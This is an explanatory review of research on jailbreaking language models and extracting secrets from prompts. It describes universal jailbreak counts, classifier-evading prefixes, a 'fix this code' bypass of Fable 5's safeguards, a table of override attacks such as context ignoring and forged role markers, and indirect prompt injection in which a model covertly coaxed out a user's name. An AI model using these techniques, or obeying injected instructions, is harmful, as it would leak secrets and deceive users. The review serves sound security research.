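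The costs in the table are FAR.AI's estimates of what an attacker with its toolkit would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. The figures for the two strongest models come from FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
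| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert hadn't tuned the combinations to either model. But an attacker with the toolkit doesn't need an expert, since random search found a universal jailbreak for hacking on Grok 4.5 for about $24.

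The zeros are good evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist common attacks much better than the other two models, but weaker evidence that no such jailbreak exists. If none of 1,000 randomly drawn combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations would. If there are 100 million combinations, as many as 300,000 could still work.

The graders also missed some successful attacks. If they did so at the same rate everywhere, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the 75% test. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted successes, but they argue that the error is too similar across models to change the ranking.

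The test also left out every attack that adapts to the target, including the suffix search of Zou and colleagues and any method that revises its prompt after a refusal. Adaptive attacks are the most effective kind against the most robust models, where fixed prompts stop making progress, but they were too expensive to run across so many requests. The models were also tested only in chat, without tools. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. FAR.AI calls the result a minimal standard, meaning that a model that fails lacks defences its competitors already use, but one that passes may still be insecure.

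Newer and more capable models aren't automatically safer. The expert's combinations produced ten biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none of those ten in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other domain. F5 Labs, which runs a separate leaderboard, gave Grok 4.5 a security score of 45.20 in August, down from 70.28 for Grok 4.3, while Fable 5 scored 98.01. Davies found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance.

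Investment in safeguards probably explains more of the difference. Anthropic added safety classifiers to its strongest model in May 2025 and OpenAI added layered defences that July, so both companies had a year or more to improve them. Testing also found no universal jailbreaks for the companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Models with downloadable weights are at the other extreme. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One of these attacks reused, unchanged, a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft their harmful requests.

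### Later models and unconfirmed claims

All four companies' models have changed since July. Gray Swan, a company that tests models and holds public jailbreaking contests, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. Among models released in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons and 2.9% with biological weapons. The rates for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. In a contest that ran from 16 to 27 November, the rates for 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

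These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because a universal jailbreak is a reusable method, while a break in Gray Swan's figures can be a single lucky reply. Even when the rate is small, repeated attempts make a break more likely. If attempts were independent, fifty of them would break GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards about half the time and Gemini 4 Neon's about 95% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figures are probably lower, unless the attacker learns from each refusal.

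People also announce jailbreaks without publishing enough detail for others to check them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that a universal jailbreak obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. They don't describe the method or give a success rate, so the claim is unverified. It would be compatible with FAR.AI's zero, because an adaptive attack could succeed where 1,500 fixed ones failed. Withholding details is often sensible, since a published jailbreak helps attackers until the developer fixes it.

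### Does a jailbroken model still give good answers?

FAR.AI's graders didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. That matters because a jailbreak may make the model worse at the task. A model that has to decode a cipher, stay in character and follow odd formatting rules might have less capacity left for the chemistry. Researchers call this loss of ability the *jailbreak tax*. If $A_0$ is the model's accuracy on a set of questions when asked normally and $A_j$ its accuracy through the jailbreak, then

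$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_j}{A_0}$$

For example, a model whose score falls from 80% to 60% when jailbroken has a jailbreak tax of 25%. A high tax would somewhat reassure developers, because attackers who got past the safeguards would receive unreliable instructions.

Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that models increasingly keep their capabilities when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from five tests of science and biology, and got most of their jailbreaks from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The questions have known answers and models will answer them without a jailbreak, so scores with and without one can be compared directly. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, since a real attacker would also look for the most effective one.

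When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 with its reasoning set to the maximum lost 7.7%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Stronger models lose less performance partly because they are better at decoding ciphers.

The jailbreak tax was higher on questions that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across models on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on one that mostly needed recall. It was also higher for jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt. In a preliminary experiment, the tax was 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent. A jailbroken model may therefore still be substantially worse at helping an attacker with a long project, and multiple-choice tests could understate this loss. These results cover only one company's models.

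The best attack in the study was Boundary Point Jailbreaking (Davies et al., 2026), which automatically searches for a prefix that makes a safety classifier misjudge a request. The prefix doesn't change the question, so the model can ignore the prefix and answer as usual. The attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers on three models, while reducing each model's performance by less than 5%. Some complex ciphers also evaded the classifiers fairly often, but they reduced the model's performance by about a third.

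Boundary Point Jailbreaking is one of the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI excluded from its test. Anthropic tested it on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but not on Fable 5, which has newer safeguards. Still, Fable 5's zero in July would be more reassuring if FAR.AI's test had included this attack.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 a dispute over the seriousness of one jailbreak took Anthropic's newest public model offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5 went to the public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the underlying model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many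 cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around those classifiers. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and described the method in a blog post. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that the researchers gave Fable 5 software with known flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but wrote patches when asked to fix it. The researchers then did some manual work to turn its output into scripts that tested those patches. The model has to find a flaw before it can patch it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses.

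Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening the Commerce Department sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which a US official confirmed to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order barred every foreign national from using them, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

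Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The company argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so recalling a model over one would set a standard that stopped nearly all new releases. It also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the threat.

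The government's case is harder to assess because most of it reached the public through unnamed officials. CyberScoop reports the reasoning that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they fell below the level Mythos had set. On this view, it doesn't matter much that weaker models could find the same flaws, because the safeguard protected a stronger model. Nobody could be sure that Friday how much further the technique would go.

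Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays a similar account from David Sacks, a White House adviser, who wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios instead that the government demanded a takedown within 90 minutes and would not explain the threat. The Executive Brief also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. That would be a strong reason to act quickly, but the report didn't make clear what evidence supported the suspicion.

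Moussouris agreed that the jailbreak was easy but thought it was a poor reason for export controls. Defenders need models to fix bugs, explain the fixes and write tests for them, and in her view a model that does this is working as it should. She wrote that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would make the model less useful for defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that security teams were already using other models for the same work.

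The best evidence on severity comes from Anthropic's own tests, published on 30 June. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and Anthropic's first statement hadn't mentioned this code. But every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Haiku 4.5.

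These results strongly suggest that what Amazon's researchers obtained was of little extra use to an attacker, but they come from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion. They also don't rule out the government's best argument, that the same request could draw out something more dangerous if aimed at harder targets, though no one has publicly shown that it would.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

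Moussouris was partly right about the downside of a fix, because the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. It may not hold for every variant, since Shen and colleagues found that in 2023 small changes in wording revived jailbreaks that a new version of ChatGPT had stopped.

### A scale for severity

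During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, initially for cybersecurity. Anthropic's early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one before. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. The table applies those axes to the public accounts of Amazon's technique.

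| Axis | What raises the score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets further beyond existing tools | Close to zero, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | The technique works on more kinds of target and task | Several flaws, but mostly one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and less skill with AI | A plain request, followed by some manual work |
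| Discoverability | An attacker can obtain the technique more easily | Very high, since programmers make such requests every day |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain, the first axis, is rated CJS-0 without further grading, however easy it is to find and use. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique is a CJS-0. The government could reply that the score should reflect everything the technique might unlock in a Mythos-class model, including abilities that Amazon's researchers didn't try to reach. That would raise the score, and discoverability would then add to the severity, because an attacker wouldn't need special skill to find the technique. The two sides mostly disagreed about capability gain.

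The draft measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is reasonable, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers already have does little harm. But it makes one model's score depend on the other models on the market. If a jailbroken Grok 4.5 counts as an existing tool, its weak safeguards lower the severity score of a jailbreak on every other model of similar ability.

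Graders may raise the final level above the calculated one but not lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough on its own, or if the developer has no fix available soon. Moussouris thought nobody could meaningfully fix Amazon's technique, which would be a reason to raise the level, but she concluded instead that Anthropic should leave the behaviour alone.

A shared scale also leaves open who grades the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft, but they point out that developers grade reports about their own models, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to play down what they find. Barton-Cooper describes sending SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and getting only an automated reply. If that account is accurate, a much worse jailbreak than Amazon's drew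 no visible response beyond that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected developer and publish statistics, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale is modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws, and it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

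Secrets held in context fall outside most of these measurements. Artificial Analysis left data privacy out of the first version of its index because the right answer depends so much on the situation. Anthropic's draft excludes techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, which the company publishes and doesn't try to protect. If a clinic's assistant gave away the door code, the leak would get no severity score under the draft because it gives nobody a new ability to attack computers, even though a stranger could use the code to walk in through the staff entrance.

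## Do jailbreak techniques also extract secrets from a prompt?

Some jailbreak techniques extract secrets very reliably, while others that defeat refusals extract nothing. The most direct evidence comes from the secret-key game, in which Evertz and colleagues put a random four-digit key in a model's system prompt and told the model not to reveal it.

Evertz and colleagues adapted 14 kinds of attack from research on jailbreaks and prompt injection. Each attack disguised or framed the same request, to print the system prompt and the key, in a different way. The researchers ran each attack 100 times on both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

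| Attack | How it works | Leaks in 100 trials, 8B | Leaks in 100 trials, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context ignoring | Tells the model to disregard its instructions and print them | 91 | 81 |
| Jailbreak prompts | Reuses known prompts written to defeat refusals | 52 | 1 |
| Refusal suppression | Forbids the usual phrases of refusal | 40 | 49 |
| Separators | Uses dividing marks to suggest that a new context has begun | 14 | 27 |
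| Forged role markers | Imitates the markers that label system and user text | 3 | 82 |
| Translation | Puts the request into various languages | 2 | 21 |
| Adversarial suffix | Adds a ready-made optimised suffix | 2 | 0 |
| Payload splitting | Breaks the request into parts for the model to join | 1 | 0 |
| Prefix injection | Dictates the opening of the reply | 0 | 45 |
| Few-shot | Shows examples of a model revealing its key | 0 | 7 |
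| Encoding | Writes the request in Base64 or a similar code | 0 | 0 |
| Scrambled spelling | Jumbles the letters within words | 0 | 0 |
| Context termination | Pretends that the previous task is finished | 0 | 0 |
| Cognitive hacking | Gives the model a role to play | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **14.6** | **22.4** |

As a control, they also asked harmless questions, such as whether the model liked pineapple on pizza. Neither model revealed the key in any of these trials, so the leaks in the table came from the attacks. (The control counted only replies that stated the key or came close to it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tests whether an adversary can infer a secret from harmless replies that never mention it.)

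The results behind the averages were uneven. On the smaller model, context ignoring and the jailbreak prompts produced 143 of the 205 leaks. On the larger model, the jailbreak prompts almost completely failed, while forged role markers went from 3 leaks to 82. The average also matters little to an attacker who can send several messages, because they can start with the best attack, which worked 91% of the time on one model and 82% on the other.

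Some of the low scores are hard to interpret. If an encoded request fails, the model may have decoded it and kept the secret, or it may not have understood the request. The suffix came from earlier research, so its failure is weak evidence of how a suffix optimised for this task would perform. Evertz and colleagues also ran both models compressed to four bits per parameter, which may have affected how well they followed either side's instructions.

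### Do larger models leak more?

Evertz and colleagues note that the larger model was slightly more vulnerable, in line with earlier work on its predecessors. They suggest that a better understanding of language may make attacks such as translation possible. They explicitly conclude only that more parameters don't necessarily make a model more robust. The results support that, but they are poor evidence that larger models are more vulnerable.

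The comparison involves only two models, both from the same family. The larger one leaked more under six attacks and less under four, and neither leaked under the remaining four. Forged role markers account for 79 of the larger model's 108 extra leaks. Without that attack, the averages would be 15.5% and 17.8%.

Zhang and colleagues compared more models in their study of prompt extraction and found only a weak correlation (0.28) between a model's score on a standard test of knowledge and the share of prompts they could extract from it. With eleven models, a correlation that small could easily be chance. Within the Llama 2 family, extraction rose with size, from 87.0% of prompts for the smallest model to 95.2% for the largest. But they extracted slightly fewer prompts from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.5.

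Capability probably matters more when the attack requires some skill from the model. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues blocked any reply that shared five consecutive words with the secret prompt, then told the model to disguise its output, for example by putting a symbol between the words. This recovered almost none of the prompts from Alpaca 7B, about 35% from Vicuna 33B and about 72% from Llama 2 70B. The three models differ in more than size, but Alpaca seems to have leaked so little mainly because it couldn't follow the attacker's instructions.

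### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

The other early experiments used models that developers have since replaced, but the results still help show how much of an attack's success depends on jailbreak technique.

Zhang and colleagues extracted secret prompts mostly without jailbreak techniques. They wrote five short requests to repeat the conversation, a couple of which included simple tricks, and had GPT-4 write 100 paraphrases. The secret prompts didn't tell the models to keep them secret, so the high extraction rates show that models readily copy out their context when asked, not that they disobey instructions to protect it.

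Their method for telling a real prompt from an invented one depends on how far repeated answers agree. The attacker sends each request in a fresh conversation and collects the answers, or extractions, $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt an extraction contains, given the other extractions. Its estimate might depend on the order in which it reads those others, so they averaged over different orderings $\pi$:

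$$P(e_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(e_i \mid \pi(e_{j \neq i}))\big]$$

Here $f$ is the trained model's estimate. The attacker keeps the extraction with the highest $P$, and $P$ also indicates how far to trust it.

The researchers asked commercial products for their hidden prompts in other languages and translated the answers back into English. A request in Japanese worked on Bing Chat although the same request in English failed, probably because a filter checked for the English text. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they compared the result with a published version of the prompt. The extracted prompt lacked three of the published sentences and had one extra. Since the same differences appeared in several languages, Anthropic had probably edited the prompt in the meantime. Agreement across languages is still imperfect evidence, because a model could make up the same text every time.

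Zhu and colleagues tested whether their jailbreak optimiser, AutoDAN, could also extract system prompts. AutoDAN needs a target opening for the model's reply, but an attacker doesn't know how a secret prompt begins. The researchers therefore trained on 25 known system prompts, searching for a single message that would make the model start its reply with the first 16 tokens of whichever prompt it had been given. They then tried the message on 25 new system prompts.

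The optimised attack worked on 95.6% of the new prompts with Vicuna 7B and 77.8% with Vicuna 13B, compared with 2% on both models for a plain request. The plain request was a single sentence, so the gap is weaker evidence for optimisation than it looks. Using roughly 100 simple requests per prompt, Zhang and colleagues extracted 83.5% of prompts from the same version of Vicuna 7B and 94.2% from Vicuna 13B. The two studies used different prompts and different tests of success, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that optimisation mainly saved the attacker some queries.

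Unlike those two experiments, the online game studied in *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) had defenders who were trying hard to keep a secret. Each player wrote instructions meant to make GPT-3.5 Turbo grant access only to someone who entered the right code. Other players tried to extract the code, or to hijack the model so that it granted access without it. The paper collected more than 126,000 of these attacks.

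Toyer and colleagues tested eight models using only attacks that had already succeeded against at least two of three reference models. The scores therefore don't show how often an ordinary attack succeeds, but the rankings are more informative. Models that resisted hijacking mostly resisted extraction too, which suggests that the two kinds of resistance have something in common. The Llama 2 chat models were an exception and did much worse on extraction. They tended to give long, helpful refusals that accidentally revealed parts of the prompt.

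Conversely, Toyer and colleagues also tested whether prompt injection attacks work as jailbreaks. ChatGPT, Claude and Bard all refused a direct request for a joke about Kim Jong Un. The researchers then adapted three attacks from the game and tried each with ten wordings of the request. One attack reliably got the joke from all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text. Getting dangerous instructions from deployed applications took more work, and for Bing Chat they had to add a handwritten jailbreak.

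The strongest early test of defences was a 2024 competition at SaTML, an academic conference on machine learning security. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes its two phases. In the first, teams defended a six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B. They could use further instructions, a filter written in code and a second language model that edited the replies. The organisers accepted 44 defences that left the model useful for other tasks. In the second, teams attacked one another's defences, and every defence failed at least once.

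Attackers broke every defence, but only 4% of the 137,063 attack conversations extracted the secret. The winning attackers adapted to each defence. Several defending teams had planted decoy secrets in the prompt. One attacking team noticed that it kept getting the same wrong answers, concluded that they were decoys, and kept telling the model to disregard them until it revealed the real secret.

Longer conversations also succeeded more often. By the organisers' counts, about 11% of conversations with four to seven attacker messages succeeded, compared with about 3% of those with one. This may be partly because attackers kept going when they seemed to be making progress. But one winning team found that starting with harmless questions made the model more cooperative later, which resembles the commitment effect in the persuasion experiments on jailbreaks.

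### Results from 2025 and 2026

Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025) found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to prompt extraction, as Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini report in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026). *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* tested attack prompts from public collections on 200 applications from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked, and the rate was at least 81% on every platform.

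They didn't know the true prompts, so they asked developers to confirm the leaks where they could. Otherwise they sent the same attack ten times, required at least seven answers with consistent content, and had two people review the logs. Like Zhang and colleagues' method, this check relies on agreement among answers.

About 52% of the applications that leaked had an instruction in their prompt not to reveal it. The prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak remained hidden, so we don't know how many of them had such an instruction, and can't measure exactly how much it helps. If all 136 did, then about 553 of the 689 applications with the instruction leaked, or 80%. If fewer did, the rate was higher. The instruction therefore evidently gave little protection against these attacks.

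All of the leaked prompts revealed how the application worked, which matters to a developer who wants to prevent copying. Only 1.6%, or about 17 applications, exposed credentials comparable to a door code, such as the keys that give access to a paid service. One popular travel planner had its key for a mapping service in the prompt. The 89% therefore mainly measures how often developers' instructions leak, although a credential stored among those instructions can leak too.

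*Just Ask* used an AI agent to attack 41 commercial models. The agent could choose from 28 techniques, including role-play, translation, appeals to authority and gradual escalation, and it learned which ones worked on each model. It reportedly extracted the instructions from all 41, and for 33 of them a single request to describe those instructions was enough.

That headline is weaker than it sounds, because an extraction counted if repeated attempts gave answers with similar meanings. Only 2% of the extractions were verbatim, while 68% contained little more than a basic identity and generic principles about being helpful and harmless. Eleven of the models named the wrong developer. A model that learned a stable description of itself in training could pass this test without revealing anything from its context.

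The controlled part of the study is better evidence because the researchers wrote the system prompts themselves. They scored how similar the extracted text was in meaning to the real prompt, with 1 being a perfect match. Across four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the average score was 0.719 with no instruction to keep the prompt secret and 0.676 with a simple one, although Claude Opus 4.5's score rose slightly with the instruction. A longer warning that described the attacks in detail lowered the average to 0.587.

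These scores would be of limited use to the clinic, since a paraphrase could capture nearly everything in its prompt and still omit the door code. The study also shows that getting a paraphrase takes little technique. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4, plain requests reached a similarity of 0.80. The full method scored slightly lower than that with three attempts and higher only with five.

In November, Serpa and colleagues published a much larger version of the secret-key game. They tested 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Each model had to guard a random 16-character string and was explicitly ordered not to reveal it through translation, poetry, riddles or games. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, attacked each model and adapted to its replies. A leak counted only if the exact string appeared.

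The attackers got the string from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. They had not yet broken another 50 and had discarded the remaining 17. This is good evidence that a determined attacker can get a secret out of most available models, although the catalogue includes many small and specialised models as well as the strongest ones. It doesn't show how often an attempt works, because one success was enough to count a model as broken. Serpa and colleagues caution that a leak doesn't show that a jailbreak would get harmful content from the same model.

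Of the 300 successes, including those against four models released after the study began, 170 involved a language other than English, and 119 of those used French. The log lists the first technique that worked on each model, so the number of French successes may partly reflect what the attackers liked to try first. Even so, translation was far more useful here than it was to Evertz and colleagues, whose attacker had only one message and couldn't adapt.

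Some evidence suggests that safety training helps protect secrets. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker that learned from each round eventually defeated every defence that relied on the model to follow its instructions. Claude models resisted longer than the other models, which the study attributes to stronger alignment training. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because Claude models also differ from the others in many other ways.

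### Why is the transfer so uneven?

Safety training changes a model's parameters so that it tends to refuse dangerous requests, whereas the clinic's order not to reveal the door code is only a sentence in the context. If an attacker can make the model disregard everything before the latest message, the model will no longer follow the order, but it will still tend to refuse dangerous requests. This would explain why context ignoring worked so well against both Llama models, and why forged role markers, which make the attacker's text look like the developer's, worked so well against the larger one. It also fits the game results of Toyer and colleagues, in which two of the three attacks designed to override a prompt didn't defeat trained refusals.

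An ordinary jailbreak tries to make a harmful answer seem acceptable, for example by setting a request for weapon instructions in a novel. In the secret-key game, printing the four digits isn't dangerous in itself. The model has been ordered not to print them, and a fictional setting doesn't cancel that order. That may be why the role-play attack never worked there.

The 52 leaks that jailbreak prompts got from the smaller model show that jailbreak techniques can sometimes extract secrets too. Many public jailbreak prompts combine several tactics, and the DAN prompts told the model to drop its usual rules, which could easily include a rule against revealing a key. Evertz and colleagues report one figure for their whole collection of jailbreak prompts, so it is hard to tell which tactic caused the leaks.

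An instruction not to reveal a secret is often its only protection, because the request that extracts it looks innocent. People routinely ask models to repeat, summarise and translate text. Models are trained to treat questions about explosives with caution, but they have much less reason to be cautious about a request to repeat the conversation. When the prompt contained no instruction to keep the secret, Zhang and colleagues could extract it with such requests alone.

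The transfer is also uneven because the attacker doesn't know the target text, so no program can search directly for a message that produces it. Zhu and colleagues had to practise on known prompts instead. The competition similarly let its teams practise against each defence with random secrets before the scored attempts began.

Attackers who don't know the secret also find it harder to tell whether they have extracted it, which is why the decoys were useful. A defender can plant a false door code that looks exactly like the real one.

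Once the model complies, though, revealing a secret is easier than giving a harmful answer, because the model only has to copy a few tokens, whereas dangerous instructions may require many steps of reasoning. A convoluted jailbreak that made the model worse at chemistry would probably still leave it able to copy a secret such as 4271.

Training may be narrowing the difference between an order in the prompt and a trained refusal. According to Serpa and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and found that this made them more robust. A model trained this way has a learned tendency to follow the clinic's order, even though it never saw that order in training. A prizewinning defence in the SaTML competition tried to get a similar benefit without training by telling the model that revealing the secret was immoral. If that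 makes the model treat disclosure as harmful, safety training helps protect the secret, but ordinary jailbreaks may then work against it too.

### Which explanations of jailbreaks still apply?

*Competing objectives* carries over most easily. The model has learned to follow instructions, and the clinic's instructions now conflict with the visitor's. Refusal suppression, which leaked the key 40 and 49 times, adds a harmless-looking rule about wording that makes a refusal harder to write. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described this kind of conflict for jailbreaks. *Just Ask* also classes its persuasive techniques as competing objectives, although it assigned the labels in advance and didn't test whether they were correct.

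The evidence for *mismatched generalisation* is more mixed. Encoded and misspelled requests got nothing from either Llama model. Translation worked better on the larger one, as the theory would predict if that model understood the other languages better. The success of French in the study by Serpa and colleagues is harder to explain, because French is common in training data and the order explicitly forbade translation. Perhaps the gap is in the models' training to guard secrets, which may be mostly in English, but the experiment can't show that.

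The idea that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply only partly applies to extracting secrets. Dictating the opening of the reply extracted the key 45 times from the larger model and never from the smaller one. A bigger difference from jailbreaking is that a refusal doesn't protect a secret very well. A reply that starts by refusing seldom goes on to give detailed instructions, but a door code is only a couple of tokens long and can fit into the refusal. Attackers in both the Tensor Trust game and the SaTML competition used this by having the model open with its usual refusal and then give the secret.

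There is also some evidence from inside the models. The researchers who tested the 1,200 applications studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how much attention each reply paid to the order of secrecy and to the attacker's message:

$$\text{DAR} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}}$$

$A_{\text{def}}$ is the average attention to the tokens of the order, and $A_{\text{adv}}$ is the average attention to those of the attack. A ratio of 0.5 means the two get equal attention per token. The ratio tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, even at the first token of the reply. They call this *attention drift* and trace it to a small initial advantage for the attacker's tokens, which the exponential in the attention calculation amplifies.

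This resembles the finding that adversarial suffixes draw attention away from a harmful request. In a leak, the model attends less to the order, as we would expect if the order is the main obstacle to leaking. But this is a correlation, and a model might attend less to the order because it is already about to comply. The researchers also built a defence that increases attention to the order, and it greatly reduced leaks. This suggests that attention to the order helps prevent leaks, but they also trained the defence to produce refusals, so the extra attention may not have caused the improvement.

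We can learn little about very long prompts from the secret-key game. Its few-shot attack, which included several examples of a key being revealed, worked seven times on the larger model and never on the smaller one. Many-shot jailbreaks needed far more examples. An attacker could write hundreds of examples with invented keys, and these might also get a model to reveal a secret.

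## What changes when the model can read files and send messages?

In the secret-key game, the attacker types the attack and reads the reply. Once a model has tools, an attacker can steal information without talking to it. Suppose the clinic gives its receptionist an agent that can read the clinic's mailbox, open files on its shared drive and send email. A stranger can't log in to the agent but can email the clinic. If that email contains instructions, they enter the agent's context when the receptionist asks for a summary of the morning's messages. The agent may then follow them, open the file that contains the door code and email it to the stranger.

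This is indirect prompt injection. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but here the user is the receptionist, a victim who only asked for a summary. The stranger is in some ways worse off than a visitor typing into the website, because they may never see the agent's replies and have to guess what the receptionist will ask. But the agent works with the receptionist's access, so a single email can lead it to open files that weren't in its context when the email arrived.

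*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can control, and a way to communicate with the outside. A mailbox provides all three, since it stores private messages, accepts text from strangers and sends replies.

Like a request to repeat the system prompt, the attack may never trigger a trained refusal, because nobody has asked for anything forbidden. The receptionist might legitimately ask the model several times a day to open a file and email it to someone outside the organisation, and doing so is wrong here only because the request came from a stranger.

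### The first demonstrations

Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues argued that when an application gives a model text from the web, this can resemble running a stranger's program.

Researchers tested Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser, and mock applications built on GPT-4. In one test, hidden text on a page instructed Bing Chat to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion. It made friendly conversation about the user's work, asked about pen names, and then offered a link with the name encoded in it. The model came up with these tactics itself, since the hidden text gave only the goal. A mock email agent read a malicious message and forwarded it to contacts in the user's address book. Another agent saved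 part of an attack in its long-term memory, so the attack resumed when a later session read that memory.

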